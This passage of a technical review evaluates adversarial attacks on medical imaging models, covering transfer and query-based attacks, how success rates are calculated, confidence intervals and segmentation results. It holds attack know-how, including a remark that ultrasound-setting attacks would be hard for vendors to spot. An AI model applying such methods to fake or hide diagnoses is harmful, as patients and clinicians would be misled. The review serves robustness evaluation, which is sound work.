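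Zhao and colleagues had ten graduate students judge 3,000 pairs of altered photographs, and the students gave the lowest ratings to images from attacks that use a trained generator. A medical evaluation needs readers who are familiar with medical images. Bortsova and colleagues recommend a blinded study with medical experts, because no similarity score has an agreed threshold for what people can see.

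Software may detect an attack that a human reader misses. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) trained simple detectors on the classifier's internal features. A detector that measured how far an image's features lay from those of ordinary images reached an AUC above 0.99 against every attack they tested. None of those attacks was designed to evade the detector, so the result doesn't apply to an attacker who knows about it.

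### Grey levels and the scale of ε

In an 8-bit image, a perturbation budget of ε equals 255ε/w grey levels, where w is the width of the intensity scale (2 for a scale from −1 to 1, and 1 for a scale from 0 to 1).

| Stated ε | Grey levels if the scale is −1 to 1 | Grey levels if the scale is 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.55 | 5.1 |
| 1/255 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 16/255 | 8 | 16 |

Bortsova and colleagues' ε of 0.02 is therefore 2.55 grey levels. Finlayson and colleagues also use 0.02 but state no scale, so theirs could be 2.55 or 5.1 grey levels. An ε written as a fraction of 255 can be ambiguous too. Ma and colleagues write ε this way but say that they rescaled the images to between −1 and 1. Their 1/255 is one grey level if they applied it before rescaling and half a grey level if they applied it afterwards.

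Some software instead subtracts an average from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation, so the conversion factor depends on the channel. The simplest check is to subtract the original image file from the altered one and report the largest difference in grey levels.

Saving the image can also change the attack. Wang and colleagues point out that many studies feed the model decimal pixel values that an ordinary image file can't store, and they recommend saving images before testing them. With a limit of 2.55 grey levels, an attacker who starts from whole-number pixels can change each by at most 2, about a fifth less than the limit, because rounding up to 3 would exceed it. Rounding also removes any change smaller than half a grey level.

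### Transfer at six budgets

Bortsova and colleagues tested six perturbation sizes, equivalent to 1.3 to 7.7 grey levels. They trained every target and surrogate from random weights on the same half of the data. Each cell gives the target's AUC under the transfer attack, then its AUC with the shuffled control noise. On unmodified images, the AUCs were 0.86 for fundus photographs, 0.75 for chest X-rays and 0.87 for lymph node patches.

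| ε (−1 to 1) | Fundus, FGSM | Fundus, PGD | X-ray, FGSM | X-ray, PGD | Lymph nodes, FGSM | Lymph nodes, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.56 / 0.85 | 0.72 / 0.86 | 0.61 / 0.75 | 0.65 / 0.75 | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.73 / 0.87 |
| 0.02 | 0.44 / 0.85 | 0.56 / 0.85 | 0.55 / 0.75 | 0.57 / 0.75 | 0.56 / 0.87 | 0.56 / 0.87 |
| 0.03 | 0.37 / 0.84 | 0.44 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.75 | 0.45 / 0.87 | 0.47 / 0.87 |
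| 0.04 | 0.32 / 0.79 | 0.37 / 0.84 | 0.51 / 0.74 | 0.49 / 0.75 | 0.38 / 0.87 | 0.41 / 0.87 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 / 0.76 | 0.35 / 0.84 | 0.51 / 0.73 | 0.47 / 0.74 | 0.35 / 0.87 | 0.38 / 0.87 |
| 0.06 | 0.33 / 0.73 | 0.34 / 0.84 | 0.52 / 0.72 | 0.45 / 0.74 | 0.33 / 0.87 | 0.36 / 0.87 |

Doubling the perturbation size from 0.01 to 0.02 made every attack stronger, but the effect of further increases varied by dataset. On fundus photographs, FGSM stopped improving at 0.04, while the control noise lowered the AUC from 0.79 at 0.04 to 0.73 at 0.06, so the larger perturbation was only degrading the image. On lymph node patches, the attack kept getting stronger and the control noise had no effect at any size. On chest X-rays, FGSM levelled off near chance, at an AUC of about 0.51, and PGD went only slightly below chance.

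The controls make FGSM's advantage over PGD on fundus photographs less impressive. FGSM reduced the AUC to 0.44 at a budget of 0.02, while PGD needed 0.03. But at the larger budgets, the shuffled FGSM noise was also more harmful than the shuffled PGD noise, as one would expect if FGSM changed more pixels by the full amount. PGD may also have been at a disadvantage because the researchers kept its step size at 0.01 throughout, which was as large as the smallest budget.

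The three first authors judged visibility by comparing a sample of original and altered images side by side. At 0.02, the perturbation was subtle but visible on chest X-rays and almost imperceptible on fundus photographs and lymph node patches, where it became noticeable at higher values. The researchers chose 0.02 for their other experiments because it was the largest value that still looked subtle in all three image types and it transferred much better than 0.01 in most of them.

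The same ε can therefore be easier to notice in one imaging type than in another. If the threat model requires changes that nobody can see, ε for X-rays would have to be below 0.02, where the attacks were weaker. If nobody looks at the image before the software processes it, visibility may not limit the attacker. Bortsova and colleagues recommend tuning ε separately for each imaging type and stating how the evaluator judged visibility. Plotting results for several values of ε lets readers apply their own limit.

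### Are medical models easier to attack?

Ma and colleagues (2021) used white-box results to argue that medical models are easier to attack than models that classify everyday photographs. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 networks on fundus photographs, chest X-rays and dermoscopy images. At ε = 1/255, PGD reduced accuracy from 91.0% to 0% on fundus photographs, from 94.0% to 0% on X-rays and from 87.6% to 0.4% on dermoscopy images. On X-rays, a perturbation of only 0.3/255 reduced accuracy to 0.6%.

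A budget of 0.3/255 allows each pixel to change by at most 0.3 grey levels, so saving the image as an 8-bit file would erase the change. The experiment shows how close the decision boundary lies to the images, but an attacker could not deliver that perturbation in such a file.

Their comparison with everyday photographs is also uneven. Any wrong answer from the two-class medical classifier counted as a success, whereas the attack in the earlier ImageNet experiment had to make models give one chosen answer out of a thousand. The X-ray classifier was also weak before the attack, with a reported AUC of only 0.61, so much of its 94% accuracy probably came from predicting the more common class.

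Ma and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. One is that fine biological textures in medical images make the model respond to large areas unrelated to the disease. The other, which they consider the main one, is that networks built to recognize a thousand kinds of object are too complex for a simple medical task. When they plotted the loss around individual images, it rose much more steeply for medical images than for photographs.

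Bortsova and colleagues doubted that the claim extends to transfer attacks, because the perturbations in their own transfer attacks became visible before the attacks were highly effective. They added that applications are hard to compare, because people may notice an attack most on the same images where it works best.

The two findings are compatible. In the formula from Demontis and colleagues, a transfer attack's effect depends on the size of the target's gradient and on how closely the surrogate's gradient aligns with it. The steep loss that Ma found means that the target's gradients are large. A white-box attacker benefits fully from this, while a transfer attacker with a poorly aligned surrogate benefits only partly.

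Bortsova and colleagues' objection doesn't hold for all of their own results. The models in their six-budget experiment started from random weights, while Ma's were pretrained. When they transferred attacks between pretrained fundus models of the same architecture, an almost imperceptible perturbation completely reversed the target's ranking. They also used only FGSM and plain PGD, the two weakest gradient-based attacks in the 2026 benchmark. Attacks that add momentum or input variation might have reached a high success rate at a smaller budget.

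Ma's conclusion is therefore well supported for white-box attacks and may also be true of transfer attacks on pretrained fundus classifiers. For chest X-rays and pathology, the evidence favours Bortsova's more cautious view, at least until someone repeats the experiment with stronger transfer attacks.

### Attackers who can query the target

A low transfer rate is weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who can query it. In the toy example from the start, the attacker had only classifier A, darkened both pixels, and failed to fool classifier B. Suppose the attacker can also query B and see its scores. The original image scores 0.40. Darkening only the first pixel by 0.01 gives 0.36, and darkening only the second by the same amount gives 0.41. The attacker now knows to darken the first pixel and brighten the second. The fourth query, (0.5, 0.5), succeeds with a score of −0.1, using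 the same perturbation budget as the failed transfer attack.

Testing every pixel in this way would take hundreds of thousands of queries on a real image, so practical attacks use search methods that need fewer. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines a score-based attack as successful if it finds an adversarial example within both a perturbation budget and a query budget. It also notes that one iteration may use several queries. An evaluator should therefore count calls to the model rather than iterations.

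In *Adversarial attacks on deep learning models for fatty liver disease classification* (2020), Byra, Styczynski and colleagues attacked a fatty liver classifier by changing three settings used to turn the raw ultrasound signal into a picture, rather than by editing pixels directly. One setting compensates for the signal's weakening with depth, and the other two set the darkest and brightest signal levels shown. The attack raises and lowers a setting slightly, compares the classifier's loss at the two values, and moves the setting in the direction that increases the loss.

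The attack fooled the classifier on 13 of the 27 images (48%) that the classifier had originally labeled correctly. With so few images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 66%. The network had also been trained on these patients' images, so the rate may not apply to new patients. Byra and colleagues give no query count, but their step sizes and limits imply that the search ends in fewer than 100 queries per image if no setting reverses direction.

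Nobody could have assigned this attack a per-pixel ε in advance, because its limits were on the settings that doctors routinely adjust to get an image they like. A transfer test with small pixel changes would not have covered it.

Koga and Takemoto (2021), in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, queried a classifier to find a single pattern that fools it on many images. Their algorithm starts with a blank pattern and tries adding or subtracting a random smooth wave. It keeps the change if the classifier's confidence in its original answers, summed over a set of images, falls. It needs the classifier's confidence scores but not its weights, gradients or training images.

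The table gives the percentage of new images on which the pattern changed the model's answer, with the rate for a random pattern of the same size in brackets. The pattern's size was limited to 4% of an average image's Euclidean (L2) norm for skin lesions and X-rays, and to 8% of the average image's largest pixel value for cross-sectional retinal scans.

| Target | Skin lesions | Retinal scans | Chest X-rays |
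|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 78.8 (13.6) | 44.9 (3.3) | 41.8 (2.1) |
| ResNet50 | 71.9 (11.1) | 69.3 (4.3) | 51.5 (5.9) |
| VGG16 | 76.6 (5.3) | 75.1 (2.0) | 50.0 (1.8) |

Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, had earlier computed white-box patterns for the same tasks. On skin lesions with Inception V3, the white-box pattern changed about 90% of answers, only about 10 points more than the query attack, which had no access to the weights. Part of that gap could be due to data, because the white-box attack used 7,000 images and the query attack 1,000. The gap was larger on chest X-rays, where the query attack changed at most about 50% of answers and the white-box patterns 80%.

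Success also depended on which diagnosis the attacker wanted. A pattern designed to produce a pneumonia reading did so on 92% to 98% of X-rays, compared with 42% to 49% for random patterns. A pattern designed to produce a normal reading reached 97% on VGG16 but did no better than random noise on ResNet50. This method would therefore suit someone faking disease better than someone hiding it. Alecci's results on class balance suggested the opposite for transfer attacks, but the X-ray set here had equal numbers of both classes.

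Koga and Takemoto say their method needs relatively few queries but give no total. The algorithm ran for up to 5,000 iterations, each testing one or two changes on every image in the set. Running all 5,000 would take 5 to 10 million queries for skin lesions and 1 to 2 million for X-rays. They argue that the number of queries matters little because the finished pattern works on any image. But at one query per second, 5 million queries would take 58 days.

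Many products show only the diagnosis. An attacker can still use that, but *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that such attacks often need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries. A vendor that logs inputs could look for this pattern. The ultrasound attack would be much harder to spot, because a few dozen versions of one scan could look like an operator adjusting the machine. An evaluator should therefore base the query budget on what the product lets a user do, and run a query attack within that budget alongside the transfer test.

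## Calculating success rates and checking them for artefacts

After running an attack, the evaluator has two predictions from the target model for every test image, one made before the attack and one after. Papers calculate a "success rate" from these predictions in several ways, and the results for a single experiment can differ by more than ten percentage points.

### Four measures of one attack

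Let x be an original image, y its correct label, and x′ the altered version the attacker computed using the surrogate. T(x) is the target's prediction for x, S(x) is the surrogate's, and # means "the number of images for which".

Raw error = #{T(x′) ≠ y} / #{all images}

Conditional success = #{T(x) = y and T(x′) ≠ y} / #{T(x) = y}

Success after fooling the surrogate = #{S(x) = T(x) = y, S(x′) ≠ y and T(x′) ≠ y} / #{S(x) = T(x) = y and S(x′) ≠ y}

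Drop in AUC = AUC on the original images − AUC on the altered images

Suppose a target classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and the surrogate also gets 850 of those right. The attack fools the surrogate on 800 of the 850, and 400 of these 800 also fool the target. The target also misclassifies 20 of the other 100 images it had classified correctly, and it still misclassifies the 100 it originally got wrong.

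| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error | (100 + 420) / 1,000 | 52.0% |
| Conditional success | 420 / 900 | 46.7% |
| Success after fooling the surrogate | 400 / 800 | 50.0% |
| Images that fooled both models, as a share of all images | 400 / 1,000 | 40.0% |

Raw error is the easiest to calculate, but it includes mistakes that the target was already making. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses it. In its results, Iterative FGSM had a success rate of 17.7% on an ordinary Inception-v3 and 39.7% on a model trained to resist attacks. Most of the other gradient-based attacks also scored between 39% and 44% on the defended model, however well they did elsewhere. Adversarial training often reduces accuracy, so the defended model most likely misclassified nearly 40% of the images before any attack. The table has no results for unaltered images to confirm this.

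Conditional success excludes errors the model made before the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) uses it to compare face deepfake detectors whose accuracy varied widely. If a detector catches 70% of fakes and an attack then fools it on 7% of those, conditional success is 7% but raw error is about 35%. *SoundBreak* (2026), which attacks the audio input of models that also process video and text, restricts its success rate in the same way to keep baseline errors from inflating it.

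The third measure, from *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), measures only how often perturbations that fool the surrogate also fool the target. The table's last row also depends on both models' accuracy and on how well the attack worked on the surrogate, so it is a poor basis for comparing experiments. But the third measure can hide a weak attack. If the attack in the example had fooled the surrogate on only 400 images, and the target on 200 of those, the third measure would still be 50%, while conditional success would fall to about 24%.

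Which of the two rates matters more depends on the attacker. A clinic that can choose which patients' images to submit can test each altered image on its surrogate and discard the failures, so the third measure better describes its chances. Conditional success is the better guide for an attacker who has to change one particular patient's diagnosis.

Papers also differ in what they count as a success on a single image. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three definitions, under which an attack succeeds if the model's answer for the altered image differs from (1) its answer for the original image, (2) the correct label of the original image, or (3) the correct label of the altered image. An attack that corrects a mistake, such as by changing the model's answer for a benign mole from malignant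 to benign, succeeds only under the first definition. The three definitions give nearly the same results when the model is accurate and the change is too small to alter the image's content, but the results can differ widely for a weak classifier or an attack that redraws the image.

A conditional drop in AUC, calculated only on the images that the target first classified correctly, is not useful. Every diseased image in that subset scores above the cut-off and every healthy one below it, so the clean AUC is always 1. The evaluator should therefore calculate the drop on the whole test set and report the clean AUC beside it, because a drop of 0.01 means little if the model started at 0.61.

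### White-box success on the surrogate and on the target

A paper's "white-box success" may refer to the surrogate or the target model. Calculating the target's transfer gap requires the success rate of attacks both computed and tested on the target.

Suppose an attack fools the surrogate on 99% of images, and the same method applied directly to the target fools it on 80%. The images transferred from the surrogate fool the target on 50%. The transfer gap is 80 minus 50, or 30 points. Subtracting 50 from the surrogate's 99 would give 49 points, and the extra 19 would come from the surrogate being easier to fool than the target.

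Mamede and colleagues avoided this problem in their averages by using each of their 60 detectors as both surrogate and target, so the average white-box rate is the same over surrogates as over targets. AutoAttack, which combines several attack methods, averaged 99.78% white-box success and 7.21% transfer success, a gap of about 93 percentage points. A second attack, which they optimised to survive small rotations, shifts and noise, averaged 99.96% and 19.52%, a gap of about 80 points. These averages can't replace a target's own white-box result, since AutoAttack's white-box rate on one detector was only 89.66%.

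Averaging over surrogates also affects the gap. Mamede and colleagues calculated a second success rate, counting an image as a success if either attack, using any eligible surrogate, produced a version that fooled the target. They excluded surrogates that used the target's network design or had trained on all of its faked images. This rate was 64.48%, which would reduce the gap to about 35 points.

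This higher rate is an upper limit because it is based on the best of 60 or 80 versions of each image (the number depends on the target), chosen after seeing the target's outputs. A pure transfer attacker can't choose this way, but a white-box attacker can test every version privately. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as fooled if any of the evaluator's attacks succeeds on it.

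### From accuracy to conditional success

Many papers report only accuracy before and after an attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give an identity that relates these to conditional success:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − conditional success)

It holds exactly in their experiments because they attack only images that the model first classified correctly. Finlayson and colleagues attacked all their test images, so converting their transfer results requires assuming that images misclassified before the attack stay misclassified after it. For dermoscopy, accuracy falls from 87.6% to 37.9%, so conditional success is 1 − 37.9/87.6 = 56.7%, while raw error is 62.1%.

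| Transferred PGD | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Raw error | Conditional success if clean errors stay errors | Conditional success if the attack corrects as many as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundus | 91.0% | 0.01% | 99.99% | about 100% | 100% |
| Chest X-ray | 94.9% | 15.1% | 84.9% | 84.1% | 89.5% |
| Dermoscopy | 87.6% | 37.9% | 62.1% | 56.7% | 70.9% |

The last column shows the other extreme, in which the attack corrects all of the 12.4% of dermoscopy images that the classifier first got wrong. Only 25.5% of the test set would then be classified correctly both before and after the attack, and conditional success would be 1 − 25.5/87.6 = 70.9%.

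The lower figure is much more plausible. Finlayson and colleagues always directed PGD at the incorrect answer, so if the target model already misclassified an image, a successful perturbation would only make it more confident in the wrong answer. A transferred perturbation can still push some images toward the correct answer, but counting them would require the target model's answers to each image before and after the attack.

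White-box PGD left none of the images correctly classified, so its success rate is 100% on both measures. The conditional transfer gap is therefore about 43 points for dermoscopy, 16 for chest X-rays and close to zero for fundus photographs. Using raw error, the dermoscopy gap is 38 points. The two measures differ more as clean accuracy falls, because when white-box success is 100%, the conditional gap equals accuracy under the transfer attack divided by clean accuracy.

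### An AUC of 0.071 with 37.9% accuracy

The dermoscopy classifier still got more than a third of the images right, yet its AUC of 0.071 means it ranked almost every pair of positive and negative images in the wrong order. For example, a test set might have ten melanomas and ten benign moles. After an attack, every melanoma scores 0.01, eight benign moles score 0.05, and the other two score 0.98. With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier gets only the eight low-scoring benign moles right, so accuracy is 40%. Every melanoma scores below every benign mole, so the AUC is 0.

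The real figures are possible only with a similar imbalance. When the classifier gets both a melanoma and a benign mole right, it has scored the melanoma above the cut-off and the mole below it, so it has ranked the pair correctly. The AUC is therefore at least the share of melanomas it gets right multiplied by the share of benign moles it gets right. If both shares had been 37.9%, the AUC would have been at least 0.379 × 0.379 = 0.144, twice the reported value.

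The correct answers must therefore have been concentrated in one class. With equal numbers of melanomas and benign moles, the classifier would have got at least 65% of one class right and at most 11% of the other. Finlayson and colleagues don't report accuracy by class, so their results can't show whether the attack mostly hid melanomas or mostly created false alarms. Calculating conditional success separately for diseased and healthy images, with a cut-off fixed before the attack, would show which it did.

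### A flat transfer rate in 3,500 configurations

The flat transfer rates in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* show how much can depend on clean accuracy. The study's four datasets are tissue slides with nine classes, skin lesions with seven, retinal images with five, and chest X-rays with 14 findings that can occur together. The researchers attacked four convolutional networks and three vision transformers at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. Judging by the number of configurations, they appear to have tested each altered image only on models in the surrogate's family.

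| Success rate across the five budgets | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | 93.1% to 94.1% | 99.5% to 100% |
| Transfer | 75.5% to 79.0% | 91.4% to 92.8% |

Besides the flat success rates, the study found almost no correlation between attack success and three measures of image change (structural similarity, signal-to-noise ratio and straight-line distance). The researchers conclude that success is unrelated to perturbation size, so a success rate alone can't describe the risk to a medical system. They recommend also reporting the size and visibility of the change.

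The recommendation is sound, but the evidence that attack success is decoupled from image change is weaker than the 3,500 configurations suggest. All three measures of image change closely follow the perturbation budget. When success doesn't vary with the budget, its correlation with each measure will also be near zero, so the correlations mostly repeat the result in the table.

The flat rates may have a simpler cause. The study used networks with ImageNet weights "without fine-tuning", so they had learned to recognise everyday objects but not to tell one skin lesion from another. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers obtained medical diagnoses from these networks, and it reports no accuracy on unaltered images. It defines success as the proportion of inputs misclassified after perturbation, without restricting this to images that the target first classified correctly.

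A model that guesses evenly among the labels is wrong on 89% of images in a nine-class dataset, 86% in a seven-class dataset and 80% in a five-class dataset. On these three datasets, average transfer success between convolutional networks ranged from 75.5% to 95.4%. Errors that the models were already making before the attack could account for most of these rates.

The small differences between attack methods also suggest that the transfer rates include clean errors. The study's six single-surrogate attacks all had average transfer rates between 80.5% and 81.4%. They include iterative FGSM and VMI-FGSM, which improves transfer by averaging gradients from around the image. When Wang and colleagues used both on everyday photographs, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, iterative FGSM fooled VGG-16 on 36.5% of images and VMI-FGSM on 70.8%. Differences like this would be hidden if the rates for all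 the attacks included the same large number of clean errors.

White-box success on convolutional networks was well above transfer success on the same models, so the white-box attacks must have changed some correct answers, and clean errors can't explain all of their success. If the convolutional networks had a clean error of 75%, conditional white-box success would be 72% to 76%, and conditional transfer success would rise from 2% at the smallest budget to 16% at the largest. Transfer success would then depend strongly on perturbation size, and the transfer gap would be more than 50 points instead of the 14 to 19 that the published rates imply.

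The chest X-ray results also have two possible explanations. Transfer success was 52.8% between convolutional networks and 100% between transformers. The paper suggests that images with several labels lead convolutional networks to learn boundaries specific to each model, while transformers converge on similar ones. It infers that convolutional systems for several findings may have some inherent robustness to transfer attacks. But the networks were not trained on these labels, so they could not have learned such boundaries from them. The transformers' 100% in both settings could also mean that they classified no X-ray correctly before any attack, which is plausible if a single wrong finding out of 14 counts as an error.

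The ensemble attack had a success rate of 93.4% in the white-box setting and 92.3% in the transfer setting. This small difference isn't a transfer gap, because the ensemble contained every model in the family, including the target.

The remaining 1.1 points may come from the averaging. Transformers make up three of the seven white-box pairs but only six of the 18 transfer pairs. If the ensemble attack fooled transformers on 100% of images and convolutional networks on 88.45%, whichever model the researchers labelled as the surrogate, the white-box average would be exactly 93.4% and the transfer average exactly 92.3%.

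A row at ε = 0 would show which of the two readings is right, because the reported success rate there would equal the clean error. The version posted on Preprints.org on 17 April 2026 has no such row. It links to code and data on the Open Science Framework, a public research archive, so anyone planning to cite the rates should first check those files and look for a later version of the paper. The code might also show that the models had some medical training that the description leaves out.

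### Checks before reporting a rate

Most of these checks need only a few extra runs, and the evaluator should do them before interpreting any gap.

| Check | Expected result | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy for each class | Close to the target's known performance | The evaluator loaded the model or prepared the images incorrectly |
| The full procedure at ε = 0 | Conditional success of 0%, and raw error equal to clean error | Resizing, saving or reloading changes the answers |
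| Control noise of the same size | Far fewer new errors than the attack causes | Much of the effect is ordinary image damage |
| Several values of ε | White-box success rises to 100%, and transfer success generally rises | The attack has a fault, or the rate consists mostly of clean errors |
| White-box and transfer results for each image | Very few images that only the transfer attack fools | The white-box attack is too weak |

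The ε = 0 run should include every step the attacked images go through. If the evaluator skips the attack code and copies the clean accuracy into the table, the check will miss any error in how that code rescales or saves images.

If the control noise is a shuffled copy of the perturbation, as in Bortsova and colleagues' study, one copy per image is enough to estimate the average damage. Carlini and colleagues recommend a more demanding test with at least 10,000 random perturbations per image, to check whether the gradient attack has missed adversarial examples that a random search can find. If the attacker gets many attempts at each image, as in the best-of-many rate for deepfake detectors, the control noise should get the same number, because a borderline image may change class after enough random attempts.

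Carlini and colleagues also suggest increasing ε until the model does no better than guessing. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image solid grey, so no classifier can stay accurate. But an attack can push AUC far below 0.5, so guessing isn't the right endpoint for that metric.

Some tests for faults in an attack are valid only for white-box attacks. In a white-box attack, it is a warning sign when a one-step attack beats an iterative one or when a larger budget lowers success. A transferred attack can do either even when the code is correct, because it can overfit to the surrogate, and because a larger step in a direction computed on another model may not harm the target more. A small dip in a transfer curve is therefore acceptable, but a curve that stays flat from the smallest budget to a clearly visible one needs an explanation.

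### Intervals by patient and by model

Suppose a transfer attack fools the target on 57% of 500 images that it first classified correctly. The usual 95% interval is

0.57 ± 1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 / 500) = 0.57 ± 0.043

or about 53% to 61%. The 500 in the formula must be the number of images in the denominator of the rate. If 500 were the size of the whole test set and the target had classified 87.6% of it correctly, the denominator would be 438 and the margin would grow from 4.3 to 4.6 points.

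The formula treats the images as independent, which they aren't if some come from the same patient. Suppose the 500 images are photographs of each eye of 250 patients. If an attack that works on one eye always works on the other, the test contains only 250 independent results, and the margin grows to 6.1 points. The true margin is probably between these figures. An evaluator can estimate it by drawing patients at random with replacement, keeping each patient's images together, and recalculating the rate for a few thousand such samples.

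To calculate a confidence interval for the transfer gap, the evaluator should resample the patients repeatedly and each time calculate the difference between white-box and transfer success on the same patients. The two rates tend to rise and fall together because some images are easy to attack with any method, and separate intervals would ignore this.

None of these intervals accounts for the choice of surrogate. Suppose five surrogates, trained identically except for the random seed, have success rates of 48%, 53%, 57%, 61% and 66% against the same target. The average is still 57%, but the 95% interval for the average over such surrogates is about ±8.6 points, twice the margin from the images alone. If the differences come from the surrogates' training, adding images won't narrow the interval much, and the evaluator would have to train more surrogates.

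Comparisons across many models need the same care. Mamede and colleagues tested 3,540 ordered pairs of surrogate and target for each attack, but the pairs came from only 60 detectors, each appearing in 118 pairs. They calculated intervals with a jackknife, removing one detector at a time, both as surrogate and as target, and recalculating the result from the remaining pairs. The second attack had an average advantage of 12.31 points over AutoAttack, with a 95% interval from 9.41 to 15.21.

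They also compared pairs that share a network design with pairs that don't within each combination of pretraining and training data, then averaged the differences over all combinations. They did this instead of comparing simple group averages because the two groups may differ in other ways. Sharing the exact network design raised AutoAttack's success by 22.34 points, with an interval from 18.88 to 25.80. These intervals still leave out variation between training runs, because the researchers trained each of the 60 detectors only once.

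## Comparing transfer rates across imaging types and tasks

In the experiment by Finlayson and colleagues, transferred PGD fooled the target on nearly all fundus photographs but only about 57% of dermoscopy images. The two tasks also differed in their datasets, class balance and clean accuracy, any of which could have affected the result, so these rates alone do not show that retinal photographs are more vulnerable than skin images.

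### What changes along with the imaging type

Dong and colleagues note that images from different sources, such as MRI, CT, X-ray and ultrasound, differ in their intensity distributions and channel configurations. The table lists the differences most likely to distort a comparison of transfer rates.

| What varies | How it affects the result | What an evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Number of classes or findings | More labels mean more ways to be wrong | Regroup the labels into disease and no disease |
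| Class balance | An attack may work in only one direction | Report missed disease and false alarms separately |
| Clean accuracy | Existing errors inflate raw error, and a weak model has little AUC to lose | Use conditional success and give the clean AUC |
| Benefit from pretraining | The target may depend heavily on public weights | Also test a target trained from random weights |
| Image resolution | More pixels can add up to a larger change in the score at the same ε | Give every model the same input size |
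| Visibility of noise | The same ε can be subtle in one image type and obvious in another | Test several values of ε and have readers judge the images |

Researchers sometimes also use different perturbation budgets for different imaging types. In one experiment, Hirano and colleagues limited the perturbation to 2% of the average image size for skin lesions and chest X-rays but allowed 6% for cross-sectional retinal scans. A higher success rate on the retinal scans could therefore reflect just the larger budget.

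Results can vary widely even within one imaging type. Le Traon and co-authors at the University of Luxembourg found that assessments of chest X-ray classifiers differed greatly with the dataset, the architecture and the measure of robustness. A fair comparison therefore needs at least two datasets for each imaging type, because with only one, a difference could come from either the imaging type or the dataset.

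### Segmentation of CT and MRI scans

Segmentation models outline structures in an image instead of naming a diagnosis. In a three-dimensional scan, they label every voxel, the equivalent of a pixel. The usual measure of success is the Dice score,

Dice = 2 × |P ∩ T| / (|P| + |T|)

where P is the set of voxels the model marks as belonging to a structure and T is the correct set. A perfect outline scores 1, or 100 on the percentage scale used below, and an outline with no overlap scores 0.

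Malik, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*, attacked six networks on four datasets. Two are convolutional (UNet and SegResNet), two use transformers (UNETR and SwinUNETR), and two use Mamba, a newer design for relating distant parts of an image (UMamba-B and UMamba-E). They trained all six from scratch on each dataset and used each as both surrogate and target. Their transfer results therefore describe an attacker who has the target's training data but uses a different architecture.

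The attacks were FGSM and a 20-step PGD with ε = 8/255, along with a frequency attack called VAFA. Any scan can be described as a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness to fine detail. VAFA alters the strength of these waves in blocks of 32 × 32 × 32 voxels, so it has its own limit instead of a per-voxel ε.

The table gives the average loss in Dice points, with white-box attacks first and transfer attacks second. Each transfer figure is the average of the published results for the 30 pairs of different networks.

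| Dataset | Gaussian noise | FGSM | PGD | VAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV: 30 abdominal CT scans, 13 organs | 0.7 | 21.9 / 5.2 | 41.3 / 3.0 | 56.2 / 40.8 |
| AbdomenCT-1k: 1,112 abdominal CT scans | 1.3 | 28.0 / 8.3 | 47.9 / 5.0 | 58.7 / 45.7 |
| ACDC: 150 heart MRI scans | 1.3 | 28.2 / 5.3 | 61.5 / 3.9 | 33.0 / 25.7 |
| Hecktor: 524 head and neck CT/PET scans, tumours | 2.3 | 26.8 / 14.1 | 38.9 / 11.6 | 26.7 / 8.4 |

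PGD did much more damage than FGSM in the white-box setting but less after transfer. This pattern held for the averages on all four datasets and for 22 of the 24 combinations of surrogate and dataset. Malik and colleagues attribute the pattern to overfitting. On the BTCV scans, PGD kept 7% of its white-box effect after transfer, while FGSM kept 24%.

VAFA kept between 73% and 78% of its effect on the two abdominal datasets and the heart scans when transferred to other networks. When Malik and colleagues separated its perturbations by frequency, the gradual changes in brightness caused most of the damage. Different networks may all depend on these broad patterns, which would explain why the attack transfers, but the study didn't test this.

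VAFA and PGD were not compared at equal perturbation budgets. VAFA's images scored closer to the originals on a measure of perceived similarity than the pixel attacks' images did on every dataset except the heart scans, so larger changes probably aren't the only reason for its advantage. But Gaussian noise is a poor control for an attack that alters frequencies. A random change of the same size to the same frequencies would show how much of the transferred damage comes from the surrogate's gradients.

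The datasets rank differently depending on the attack. Transferred PGD reduced performance most on the head and neck scans and least on the BTCV scans, whereas transferred VAFA reduced it by far the least on the head and neck scans. Malik and colleagues describe a general lack of transfer on the head and neck dataset, but FGSM and PGD both transferred better there than on any other dataset.

Grouping the datasets by scanner does not help either. The two abdominal CT datasets gave similar results for every attack. The head and neck scans also include CT but gave very different results, and the task for those scans was to outline tumours instead of organs. The size of the structure also affects the Dice score. Missing 20 voxels lowers the score to 99 for a 1,000-voxel organ, but to 75 for a 50-voxel tumour.

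The low white-box figure for the head and neck scans, 38.9 points, may also be an artefact of how the Dice score was averaged. After white-box PGD, all six networks scored between 33 and 35. If the score averages the primary tumours, the affected lymph nodes and the background, a network that misses every tumour would still score about 33, because almost all of the background would be correct. The average tumour score would then have fallen from about 60 to about 1. PGD would have done almost all the damage it could, so the low figure wouldn't be evidence that these models were hard to attack.

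Transfer also varies widely between pairs of networks, which averages don't show. On the head and neck scans, PGD computed on UMamba-B lowered SegResNet's score by 25.1 points but UNETR's by only 3.3. UMamba-B contains convolutional layers, so it has more in common with SegResNet than with UNETR. Mamede and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their deepfake experiments, where transfer depended on the combination of surrogate, attack and target. Sharing a network design mattered most for one of their attacks, and sharing pretraining and training data mattered most for the other.

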